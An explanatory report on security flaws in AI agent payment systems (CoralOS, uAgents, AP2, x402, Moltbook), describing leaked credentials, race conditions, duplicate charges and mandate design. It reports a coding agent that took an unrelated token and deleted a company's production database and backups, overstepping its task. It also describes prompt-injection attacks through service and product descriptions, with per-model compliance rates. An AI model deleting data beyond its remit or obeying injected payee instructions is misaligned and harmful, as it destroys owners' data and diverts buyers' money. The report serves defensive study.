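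The fix is to keep keys in a separate secret store, which the harness reads when it starts, and to exclude any file that contains a key from published code. A leaked key needs to be replaced, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies that other people have made. Many owners don't replace their leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked.

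Private keys for cryptocurrency wallets can also be stored insecurely. Louck found that uAgents saves two private keys, one that proves the agent's identity and one that controls its wallet, in an unencrypted file in the folder the agent runs from. The file has default permissions, so other programs on the same machine may be able to read it. The developer could encrypt the file and restrict it to one user account, or move the wallet key to a separate service that signs payments without releasing the key. Preventing theft matters more for a wallet key than for an API key, because a merchant can cancel a stolen API key, but the owner of a stolen wallet key can only try to move the money before the thief does.

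uAgents can also lose a key altogether. When an agent first starts, the code generates two random keys, uses one and saves the other. After a restart, the agent loads the saved key and has a different wallet, and nobody can get at money sent to the first one. To fix this, the code has to generate the key once and save that same key.

### Web addresses and logs

CoralOS gives each agent a random secret that authenticates it for one session, and puts the secret in the web address that the agent calls. This is risky because servers and monitoring tools routinely record addresses. CoralOS ships with very detailed logging, which writes the full address, including the secret, to the server's log. Anyone with access to the log, such as staff or a monitoring company, could copy the secrets of agents that are still running.

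To confirm this, Louck took a secret from a test server's log and used it to open the agent's session. Someone with the secret could follow the agent's tool calls, run up the operator's model costs and submit payment claims without permission.

In its documentation, Coral tells developers never to log this secret and says that it stops working when the session ends. The expiry helps if a thief finds an old log, but it helps less if the thief is watching a live one, since in Louck's test the secret appeared there within 138 milliseconds of the session's start. The agent's own process had printed its startup settings, including the secret, to the log, so CoralOS needs to close this leak as well as the one through the web address.

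*AIP-Bench* recommends moving the secret from the address to the request's authorization header, which ordinary access logs leave out, and replacing all existing secrets. Coral's server already accepts its other API keys this way. An operator who can't change the code can choose a less detailed logging level. A filter of the kind Louck proposes can only warn about the address, because CoralOS itself decides where the secret goes. To close the other leak, either the agent must stop printing its settings or the logging software must mask secrets before writing them.

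The Python and Go versions of AP2's sample code have a similar problem, because both write signed mandates to their debug logs. A mandate can't pay for anything by itself, but a service that issues payment credentials accepts it as proof of the buyer's permission. The operator should turn off debug logging in live systems and record an identifier for each mandate instead of the mandate itself. Support staff investigating a late delivery need the order number and the total, but not the mandate or the token.

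### Servers that do not check who is calling

The merchant server in AP2's Python sample offers five tools, from searching the inventory to completing a checkout, and none of them authenticates the caller. When Louck called it without a credential, the server returned a message that the mandate could not be found. A properly configured server would have refused the call. The message shows that the request reached the checkout code, although Louck did not complete a purchase. The fix is to require a credential for every tool and reject unknown callers before any other code runs.

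AP2 also has a credentials provider, a service that releases a payment credential when an agent presents a valid mandate. The Python sample checks the mandate but not who is presenting it, while the Go sample also checks the caller against a list of approved callers. Without that second check, a mandate works like a bearer credential, which makes the mandates in the debug logs more valuable to a thief. Louck did not test the two flaws together.

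Even the check on the mandate can fail if a file is missing. The provider should confirm that the mandate's signature traces back to a trusted issuer, and it reads the list of trusted issuers from a certificate file. Without that file, the list is empty, so the Python code skips the check and accepts a mandate that anybody could have signed. According to *AIP-Bench*, the file is absent from a default installation. A safer program would fail closed by refusing to start until someone supplies the file.

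The same service reads the buyer's email address from the agent's message and returns that buyer's payment methods. It doesn't check whether the agent may act for that buyer, so an agent with a genuine identity could obtain another customer's credentials. This is a failure of authorization, and better authentication alone would not fix it. The service needs to tie each agent to particular buyers when the session begins and refuse requests about anyone else. Louck classes the flaw as a gap in AP2's specification, which does not enforce this link, so a developer could follow the specification and still leave the link out.

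### Limits of the study and the vendors' replies

Louck is the only author, and the AP2 results concern sample code, not a live payment service. AP2's website presents the card payment scenario as a sample. A company that handles real cards would presumably add authentication before opening a checkout to the internet. But developers do copy samples, and the version they copy affects which flaws they inherit. Of the 14 AP2 flaws, three occur only in the Python version, eight occur in both versions, and three come from the specification.

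Louck states that the attacks work on default configurations, but this is doubtful for at least one, in which CoralOS accepts requests that another website sends from a user's browser. Coral's documentation lists the setting that allows this as off by default, though the documentation may describe a different version from the one Louck tested.

Louck notified all three vendors on July 6, 2026 and planned to publish the full details on October 4. Google's bug bounty program for open-source software declined the AP2 reports. That decision was about what the program covers or pays for, so it does not settle whether the flaws exist. Coral and Fetch.ai had not replied when the paper appeared in late July. CoralOS 1.4.0 fixed one of the 11 flaws, a bug that could have let an agent overspend its budget, but still put the secret in the web address. As of early December, none of the three vendors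 appears to have published a further reply or fix.

Coral has fixed flaws of this type before. OSV's *CVE-2026-30969*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how someone who obtained or guessed a session's identifier could impersonate an agent. Another entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-30968*, describes a connection point that did not properly check whether an agent belonged to the session. Version 1.1.0 fixed both, along with a third flaw that the US government's vulnerability database classifies as missing authorization (NVD's *CVE-2026-30970* (2026)).

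### One missing database setting at Moltbook

An exposure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, affected real users. On January 31, 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the researchers had found a database key in the code the website sends to every visitor.

Supabase, the company that provides the database, allows that key to be public because it only identifies the project. A separate setting, row-level security, determines which records a caller can read or change. Moltbook had not set it up, so anyone with the key could read or change any record in the database.

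The database contained API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Wiz lists no card numbers or other payment data among them. The agents' keys gave control of their Moltbook accounts, which could post messages but not spend money. Some of the private conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. The OpenAI keys came closest to payment credentials, because a thief could have used them to run up charges on their owners' accounts.

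Moltbook took about three hours and several attempts to close the gap. The first fix protected three tables but left the private messages open. After the second, strangers could still edit public posts, which could have put hidden instructions in front of thousands of agents. Wiz then found more unprotected tables. An operator making the same repair should test every table for both reading and writing, using only the public key. Starting with all access blocked and opening only what the website needs is safer still.

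### Keys in the model's context

The OpenAI keys on Moltbook also illustrate a leak that no database setting can prevent, since a model can repeat any key in its context. (People could also post on Moltbook while posing as agents, so a model did not necessarily write every message that contained a key.)

A key can enter the context without anybody pasting it there. An agent that can open files on its host computer may read a configuration file containing a key while it is looking for something else. Many harnesses also log the context to help engineers trace failures, which creates another copy of the key.

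A harness exposes payment credentials when it gives the model the credential itself or access to the file where it is stored. The harness should instead show the model only a label and substitute the credential after the model has finished writing the call. It should also remove credentials from tool results, since a poorly built merchant server might repeat the credential in its reply.

The model can still ask the harness to use a key it cannot see, and the damage then depends on what the key allows.

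### A domain key that could delete a database

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, and the backups stored with it (Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*). Car rental businesses use the company's software for reservations, payments and customer records (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane).

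The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with a single API call, which took nine seconds.

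PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway did not offer a token limited to domains. According to The Daily WTF, Railway's tokens had only a handful of permission levels, and even the narrowest allowed any action within one environment, including deleting its storage. Authentication worked as intended, because the token was genuine. The loss was so large because a token meant for a minor job had authority over the whole live system.

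PocketOS could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read, and stored its backups where the token gave no access. Only Railway could offer narrower tokens or require a second confirmation before a deletion. A shop faces the same problem if its payment provider's key for looking up refunds can also issue them. An agent checking whether a buyer had been refunded could then issue a second refund by mistake.

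The accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, while VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data. None of these accounts mentions exposed payment data. The token might also have given access to payment records, depending on what PocketOS stored in the environment, which the accounts do not specify.

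### Wallets without a spending limit

A credential can have too much authority even if it never leaves its owner's machine. In October 2026, the security firm V12 published a flaw in the standard software for x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for data or computing. When a server requested payment, the default payment client accepted the first option the server listed, with no limit on the amount. A malicious server could have requested the wallet's entire balance in a supported currency, as The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) reports.

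The risk was limited to agents that signed payments automatically in applications that set no limit of their own. For those agents, the harness could have used the wallet key to sign payments that emptied the wallet, even if the key itself stayed secret. V12 also found that a malicious server could get an agent to sign a login message for a different website, which would have let the server misuse the agent's identity as well as its money. Neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation, which maintains the software, has reported any attacks.

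The foundation fixed both flaws on August 18, two months before V12 published them. The new default allows at most $1 per payment, and only in US dollar-pegged digital currencies that the software recognizes. That is enough for a delivery quote, and an operator whose agent needs more can raise the limit.

Operators get the new limit only if they update, and many may not know they should. The foundation listed the changes in its release notes without calling them security fixes and published no security advisory. On October 23, The Hacker News found that npm audit, which checks JavaScript and TypeScript packages for known flaws, gave no warning about the last version without a limit.

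## Interface faults that change the payee, the amount or the number of orders

An order can also go wrong even if no key or card number leaks. The software uses a valid credential with permission, but the money goes to the wrong account, the total exceeds the budget, or the merchant charges twice for one purchase. These are faults in the order logic, the rules that determine an order's item, price, quantity, payee, delivery and payment status. Some of these faults require an attacker, but a slow network can cause others.

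### A payment address from an unverified source

Software should pay an address only if it can confirm that the address belongs to the intended seller. Louck found that CoralOS breaks this rule when it hires an agent from another operator's server. It gets the wallet address from that server and uses it without checking who controls the wallet. In a test, a malicious server supplied an attacker's address, and CoralOS's own code accepted it as the recipient.

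Louck couldn't complete the transfer because of a limit on free test currency, so the test shows only that CoralOS would prepare the wrong payment. A blockchain probably wouldn't stop that payment, since it doesn't check whether an address belongs to the right seller.

This fault does not depend on the model, so the fix belongs in the software. An operator could require sellers to sign their payment address with a key tied to a verified identity, or keep a list of approved payees. If the shop's software had checked Claudius's messages against such a list, it would also have caught the Venmo account that Claudius invented. None of the three platforms in the study comes with a list of approved payees.

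### Service descriptions that name a different payee

An attacker can also change the payee by giving the model false instructions. CoralOS downloads descriptions of agents for hire from a marketplace without checking that the descriptions are genuine, so someone who controls or impersonates the marketplace can add such instructions to them. In Louck's example, the attacker adds a false marketplace policy to a payment service's description, requiring all payments to go through a "settlement address" that belongs to the attacker.

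Louck tested whether models would comply by running 180 trials on each of eight models, with three versions of the instruction and three settings for output randomness. A trial counted as compliance only if the model chose the attacker's address as the destination, so a refusal that quoted the address did not count.

| Model | Released | Chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 100% |
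| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 100% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025 version) | 2025 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0% |

All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about a year old or more by December 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models. Age does not explain the differences, since Claude 3 Haiku is the oldest of the eight and never complied. Louck credits the resistant models' alignment training and argues that size is not decisive, but in Google's pair the smaller model always complied and the larger one never did. The eight models differ in too many ways to settle the question.

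A result of 0% in 180 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. Among the resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as a prompt injection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the address without comment, so its operator would not have learned that somebody had tampered with the marketplace.

### Two orders against one budget

A budget holds only if the software checks the balance and deducts the order in one indivisible step. Suppose an agent has $100 to spend and places two $60 orders at almost the same moment:

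1. Order A reads the budget and finds $100.
2. Order B reads the budget and also finds $100.
3. Order A passes the check, because $60 is less than $100, and the payment goes through.
4. Order B passes the same check, and its payment goes through too.
5. The software deducts both orders. The agent has spent $120.

If each order writes back the balance it calculated ($100 − $60), the record will show $40 remaining. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations.

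Louck measured the same kind of race in a reproduction of AP2's sample code for single-use payment tokens. The code checks that a token is unused, makes the payment and then marks the token as used, about 70 lines later. Two requests tried to spend the same token in 200 trials of each setup:

| Server setup | Trials in which the token paid twice |
|---|---|
| One worker process | 0% |
| Two worker processes, 0.1 milliseconds between check and mark | 30% |
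| Two worker processes, 2 milliseconds between check and mark | 57% |
| Two worker processes, started in step | 100% |

A single worker process, meaning one running copy of the server program, never failed because it finished each request before starting the next. A developer can therefore miss the bug by testing with one worker and then running several in a busy shop. Even a single worker could pay twice if the code handled other requests while it waited for a bank to reply. Each trial sent two requests for the same token at the same time, so the failure rates do not measure how often real orders collide.

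The usual fix is a single database instruction that marks the token as used only if it is still unused. With this fix, Louck recorded no double-spending in 200 trials, even with four copies of the checking software running at once. CoralOS's budget bug was also a race condition, fixed with a lock that makes requests run one at a time.

Races also occur in live payment systems, where the seller may be the one who loses money. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested Coinbase's official facilitator, a service that checks and settles x402 payments for merchants. In each of 50 rounds, they sent 20 simultaneous requests carrying the same signed payment to a merchant they ran themselves. In 6% of rounds, the merchant delivered twice but received only one payment. They also cite a report from a live system in which four of five simultaneous requests received the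 same proof of payment.

In another test, Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service with a spending allowance of one cent. The service answered all 50 but collected payment for only four. The researchers attribute the 46 failed payments to an overdrawn allowance, but the four successful payments came to only about a tenth of the allowance, so overdrawing does not by itself explain the failures.

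The problem affects more than one provider. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examined 15 major facilitators and found 31 vulnerabilities, which it attributes to mismatches between what the software checks and what it then executes.

### A lost reply and a second charge

Suppose the agent asks the merchant to complete the $118.92 order with a card the merchant has on file. The merchant charges the card, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent gets only a timeout error, which doesn't show whether the order went through, never reached the merchant or is still in progress. The buyer may get no shoes if the agent gives up, or may pay $237.84 for two pairs if it sends the order again.

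An idempotency key, a label that identifies repeats of the same request, prevents the second charge. The harness creates the label, say "shoes-order-1", and sends it with the first request. The merchant stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the merchant returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. If the first request never arrived, the merchant processes the second one normally.

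According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is safe when either the agent reuses the original key and the provider guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. An order history that doesn't list the shoes doesn't prove this, because the charge may still be in progress.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee that the buyer gets exactly one order. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had never arrived. An agent that eventually resends missing orders will therefore also resend the delayed one, and the buyer will get two. Waiting before the retry helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

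Li also measured how often agents duplicate an action, using six simulated services that included billing, email and customer support tickets. At first, only two of the eleven operations where a repeat would do harm accepted a key. In a second version, all of them did. These are the duplicate rates for four models combined (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash):

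| What went wrong | Few operations accept a key | All accept a key |
|---|---|---|
| The request succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request took effect after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When a reply was lost, six of the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether the first request had worked before resending it. But a check doesn't reveal a request that is still in transit, and when the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives no error that would prompt it to check.

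The high rates come mostly from operations that don't accept a key, such as sending an email. Billing accepted keys from the start. For the six strongest models, the duplicate rate on operations with a key was 1.5%, excluding requests that the network delivered twice. If the merchant accepts keys, an agent using one of these models is therefore more likely to send two emails about the shoes than to pay for them twice.

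Every task told the agents to perform each action exactly once, an instruction few buyers would think to add. When Li removed it in a test of six models, the duplication rate for late requests rose from 58% to 71%.

The harness can also cause duplicates without the model's involvement, because many software libraries automatically resend a request that times out. When Li added this behavior, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The library had resent the request before the model saw any error.

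Waiting was slower and less accurate than using keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents in a harness that allowed an hour before checking got 84% of runs right, and each run took about 50 minutes. When every operation accepted a key, agents got 92% right in under a minute.

A safeguard in Li's harness raised the rate at which one model, GPT-6 Sol, duplicated late requests from 50% to 71%. After receiving a message that the harness would check before any retry, the model asked a person for help less often, but the harness's check could not detect a request in progress either.

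### How an agent defeats the key

A key works only if every attempt carries the same one. The code behind a conventional checkout can create the key once and reuse it, but a model that writes its own requests may leave the key out or change it. Li examined retries of late requests in the version where every operation accepted a key:

| What the agent did | Retries | Share that caused a duplicate |
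|---|---|---|
| Reused the original key | 432 | 0% |
| Sent the first attempt without a key | 56 | 68% |
| Made a new key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

The agent sometimes made a new key by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The suffix correctly marks the request as a retry, but the merchant's software treats it as a different order. The same thing happens if the agent responds to a timeout by opening a new cart with the same shoes and a new key. The merchant has no reason to reject the second order, since some buyers do want two pairs.

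Keys that software calculates can change too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a block of time. The key therefore changes if the model writes "Apt 4" in the first request and "Apartment 4" in the retry, or if the retry falls in the next block of time. Conversely, a buyer who deliberately orders a second identical pair within the same block might receive only one. Li suggests it would be better for the harness to assign one key to each intended action and override any key the model supplies on a retry.

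A misleading label can also make a model abandon a valid key. Liu and colleagues told three OpenAI models how the key worked, then asked what to do after a timeout. When the prompt contained only the valid key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key, the model reused the valid one in 39 trials if the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 if it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". With the second label, it used the invalid key in 11 trials and left the problem unresolved in 19.

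GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. The tasks involved software development, the models answered without reasoning first, and the label made the mistake easy to make. Still, a shopping agent's context could easily contain the key from an earlier order, for example in a log.

### Prices and stock that change before payment

A merchant should take payment only if the price and stock still match what the buyer approved. The risk of a mismatch is greatest for browser agents, because they act on a page they read several seconds earlier.

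*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents of this type. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked, and all ten agents went ahead. All ten also tried to buy an item that had sold out in the meantime. The researchers timed the changes to fall between the look and the click, so the test shows that the agents did not check again before acting. It does not measure how often real prices change in that interval.

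The agents typically needed 5 to 15 seconds to choose an action. A person may take longer, but is likely to notice when the price on the screen changes. Telling one of the agents to watch for changes made no measurable difference. Software that checked the page for changes immediately before each click prevented every failure in that agent's tests, and cut the time between the last look at the page and the click from about 10 seconds to 0.13. But it can also halt the agent when an advertisement refreshes, which could be a nuisance on a busy shop page.

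Agents that work through APIs have the same weakness when they check something in one tool call and use it in a later one. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined three defenses, which reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

In the shoe order, the price comes from the merchant's server, so an outdated product feed can't set the final charge. But the price can still change between the cart and the payment. If the shoes go from $99 to $105, the total rises from $118.92 to $125.40, above the buyer's ceiling. The merchant should then refuse to complete the order and return the new total for approval.

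Stock is harder to get right, because another buyer can take the last pair at any moment. Sadanani reports that one platform asked Stripe whether its stock checks happen down to the millisecond. Faster checks leave less time for another buyer to take the pair between the check and the order, but the merchant has to reserve the pair to prevent it.

### Old web bugs and what agents add

Most of these faults are older than shopping agents. Ling and colleagues trace the race conditions in x402 to a 1996 study of programs that check a file and then use it, and compare x402's payment flaws with those researchers found in online checkouts in 2011. Lost replies and duplicate charges are at least as familiar to engineers.

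Agents give these bugs more chances to occur because they can send many requests at once, pause between looking and acting, and may rebuild a request when they retry it. They probably cause more race conditions, outdated prices and duplicate orders, but the evidence comes mainly from tests that deliberately provoke these faults. *Agentic Commerce Is Not Solved*, a guide for merchants, found no published accuracy rate for agents' orders, so nobody can yet say how much more often they go wrong than people's orders.

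The poisoned service description is the newest of these faults. A conventional checkout takes the payee from its settings, so text in a service description cannot change it. The closest precedent is invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends a company's accounts department new bank details for a real supplier.

Most documented cases from live systems concern x402. Ling and colleagues describe how a facilitator can stop waiting before the blockchain has confirmed a payment and report the payment to the merchant as failed. If the payment then goes through, the merchant has the money but no record of it. The buyer is charged without receiving the service, an outcome that *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) lists among its attacks. An agent that responded to the reported failure by signing a new payment would pay twice.

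## What signed authorizations and limited payment tokens prevent

Limited payment tokens and AP2's signed mandates both restrict what a faulty or manipulated agent can do with a buyer's money. A token limits how the payment credential can be used, while a mandate gives other companies a signed authorization to check before they release money or goods. How well either design protects the shoe order depends on which parts of the request (one pair in size 10, at most $120, by Friday) are turned into limits that ordinary software can check.

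### The order with a limited token

In an Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) checkout with Stripe's shared payment token, the buyer approves the $118.92 cart, the operator obtains a token for that seller and amount, and the merchant uses it to charge the card. If the order falls through before the charge, the operator can revoke the token. The example request in ACP's *Delegate payment* also limits the token to one use and one checkout session, so the merchant can't apply it to a different cart. In Stripe's version, the link to a particular cart is optional.

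The maximum on a Stripe token comes from the cart, not the buyer's request, so if the cart came to $126, the operator would request a token for that amount and the payment would go through. Once the operator creates the token, it limits what anyone can do with the credential. Before that, the buyer's approval is the main check on the cart.

### The order with signed mandates

With AP2, the buyer signs limits on the order, and several companies check the finished order against them. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits before a cart exists, and a closed form, which approves one particular cart. (Version 0.1 had an Intent, a Cart and a Payment Mandate, and some researchers still use those names.)

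A buyer who is present approves the closed mandates directly and doesn't need the open ones. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout can often do the same job. If the buyer leaves the agent to work alone, the shoe order has six steps:

1. The agent searches the shops and drafts both open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable products and merchants and a quantity of one. The Payment Mandate lists the permitted payees and sets a maximum of 12,000 cents.
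2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls, shows the drafts to the buyer. The buyer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the agent's private key.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items, the prices and the total.
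4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout. The Payment Mandate also gives the payee, the card and the amount, 11,892 cents.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the buyer's payment credential, first checks the amount and the payee against the open Payment Mandate. The merchant checks the items against the open Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
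6. The merchant and the processor return receipts. The merchant's receipt includes the order number.

The credential in step 5 can itself be a limited token, so one order can use both designs.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* treats the check on the items as a matching problem. Let R be the number of units the mandate requires, C the number in the cart, and F the largest number of cart units that the software can match to the mandate's list. The order passes only if

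F = R = C

For the shoes, R is 1. If the agent adds a second pair, C rises to 2 and the order fails. If the agent instead picks a pair that isn't on the list, F falls to 0 and the order also fails.

This check covers size only if the merchant includes it in the product identifier. In AP2's worked example, the identifier for a sneaker ends with the women's size 9. If a merchant used one identifier for every size, the software would have no size to compare.

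The Friday delivery requirement is harder to enforce because none of AP2's standard constraints covers delivery. The "execution date" constraint limits only when the payment happens. Developers can define new constraints, but a delivery limit would help only with merchants that check it.

The price ceiling has a standard constraint, but the documentation is confusing about units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the maximum as a whole number of cents, then uses 100.50 in an example. The example for the separate constraint, which sets a budget over several purchases, uses 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who entered the $120 shoe ceiling as 12000 in the budget constraint might authorize $12,000.

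### AP2's assumption about agents

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and that agents "MUST be considered potential attackers." The designers therefore try to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

Several of the steps above follow from this. The trusted surface can't be a language model, because the buyer relies on it to show accurately what the agent drafted. Each company must run its checks in ordinary code, even if it uses a model for everything else. The credential provider releases the payment credential only after checking the mandate. If a hidden instruction makes the agent choose a bad pair of shoes, the mandate should still limit the loss to $120 and the purchase to a merchant on the list.

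The $120 limit assumes the agent can use the open mandate only once. If it makes k purchases on the same mandate, the buyer could lose up to k × $120. AP2 forbids the agent to sign another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, but it allows and does not require the credential provider, card network and payment processor to reject overlapping purchases. This is a weak point because the only requirement is on the agent, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. An operator who wants the $120 limit to hold should choose a credential provider that enforces single use.

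### Five failures, two designs

The table compares the token with AP2 in both modes. "Recorded" means the signed documents contain the mistake, but the payment goes through unless the buyer notices it.

| Failure | Limited token | AP2, buyer approves the cart | AP2, agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the token | Blocked, unless the thief controls the seller | Blocked, if the processor checks which checkout it belongs to | Blocked, on the same condition |
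| Size 9 instead of 10, for $118.92 | Passes | Recorded | Blocked, if the mandate lists only size 10 identifiers |
| The agent invents a product feature | Passes | Passes with valid signatures | Passes with valid signatures |
| The agent loses the $120 limit and picks a $126 order | Passes, unless the buyer notices | Recorded | Blocked |
| Someone alters the payee | Blocked after the token exists, but not before | Blocked after approval, recorded before it | Blocked, if the mandate lists the payees |

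Signed mandates help most with enforcing the spending limit. If context compaction removes "$120" from the text the model sees, the mandate the buyer signed still contains the limit as 12,000 cents, so the credential provider would refuse the $126 order. An operator could get a similar result with a limited token by storing the limit outside the model's context and refusing to request a token for more than that amount.

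The result for the wrong size is less reliable than the table suggests, because it depends on the merchant to check the items. The credential provider sees only the Payment Mandate, so a payment of $118.92 to a permitted payee looks correct. UCP describes the Checkout Mandate as protection for the business and the Payment Mandate as protection for the funds. A merchant that compares the cart with the mandate will catch the wrong size, but a dishonest one could skip the check and sell the pair anyway. The agent also drafts the list, so if it writes the identifier for size 9, the buyer has to spot the error on the trusted surface.

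An attacker can't alter the payee once the operator has named the seller in a token. But if the software takes the seller's identity from an unverified source, as CoralOS did with wallet addresses, it will request a valid token for the wrong seller.

Neither signed authorizations nor limited payment tokens can block a purchase based on a feature the agent invented. Suppose the agent tells the buyer that the shoes are waterproof, although the listing never claimed this. The product, size, price and payee all match what the buyer authorized, so software has no discrepancy to detect. The false claim may not appear in the signed checkout at all, because the agent made it in the conversation.

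### Manipulation before the signature

A merchant can exploit the same gap by changing the information the agent relies on before anyone signs. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on version 0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid an instruction in one description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of those trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the buyer's request.

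The test measured rankings, and a buyer who was present could still have rejected the cart. With only ten trials, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. But the mandates remained valid, because the manipulation happened before anything was signed.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how much AP2's constraints would catch. They collected cases in which false merchant claims had changed an agent's order, using 27 model versions from six organizations. They then ran two of version 0.2's constraints, the payee list and the amount ceiling, on the results:

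| What the merchant's claim changed | Cases | Rejected by the two constraints |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | All, by the payee list |
| The price | 534 | All, by a ceiling at the requested price |
| An extra item, with no change in the total | 597 | None, by the ceiling |
| A more expensive product in place of a cheaper one | 567 | All with a tight ceiling, but not with a generous one |

This is good evidence for the two constraints, but the researchers applied them to recorded outcomes and did not run the whole autonomous purchase. They also did not test AP2's check on the items, which should catch most of the extra items because C would exceed R. The constraints also work only if someone fills them in, and AP2's sample for buyers who are present leaves them empty.

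In another test, merchants lied about stock or the product range to steer the agent toward a more expensive item. This worked in 73.3% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked availability with the merchant or suggested something else. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the rates may be out of date.

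Louck and colleagues also designed their own checks, which compare the cart with the listing the agent saw. These caught forged prices, extra items and substituted payees, but rejected none of 68 carts that resulted from false statements about stock or the product range. Each of those carts contained a real product at its displayed price.

A further proposed rule for such cases has the software ask the buyer to confirm when the buyer has stated no budget and the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that stated no budget, but none of the 8 that stated one.

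Their argument that stating a budget removes the interruptions without reducing coverage doesn't hold for the shoe order. A budget limits the loss from a false claim but doesn't reveal the manipulation. The buyer has set a limit of $120, so the rule wouldn't trigger an interruption if a false claim moved the agent from an $80 pair to the $99 one.

### A lookup that comes before the mandates

An agent usually has to look up the buyer's cards before anyone can draft a closed Payment Mandate, and no constraint covers this lookup. In Debi and colleagues' tests, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials, and the agent partly attempted it in 3 more. Louck and colleagues tested a version in which the instruction came from a merchant, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model that AP2's sample agents used by default.

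Both groups would take the decision away from the model. Debi and colleagues recommend separately checking each data request against the logged-in user's identity. Louck and colleagues would have the agent send only a session number, which the credential provider matches to the right customer, so the agent could not name someone else. The protocol's vendor accepted their report as a bug of moderate severity and had not finished the fix when the paper appeared in September 2026.

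### Mandates used twice or in the wrong place

A valid mandate can also cause problems after the buyer has signed it. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study for eBay, found that version 0.1 of the protocol required valid signatures and expiry dates. It did not require the company receiving a mandate to check whether someone had already used it or, at the moment of payment, whether it was for that merchant. An agent that sent the shoe order again too soon could therefore pay twice with one approval, and someone who found a mandate in a log could reuse it deliberately.

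They propose two checks. Each mandate carries a random number, which the verifier records in a single indivisible step and never accepts again. The mandate also carries a hash of its intended setting,

H = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, permitted action)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The verifier recalculates H from the request it has received and rejects the mandate if the two values differ. An operator needs both checks. The random number does nothing to stop a thief who uses the mandate first, at another merchant, and the hash does nothing to stop a second charge at the right one.

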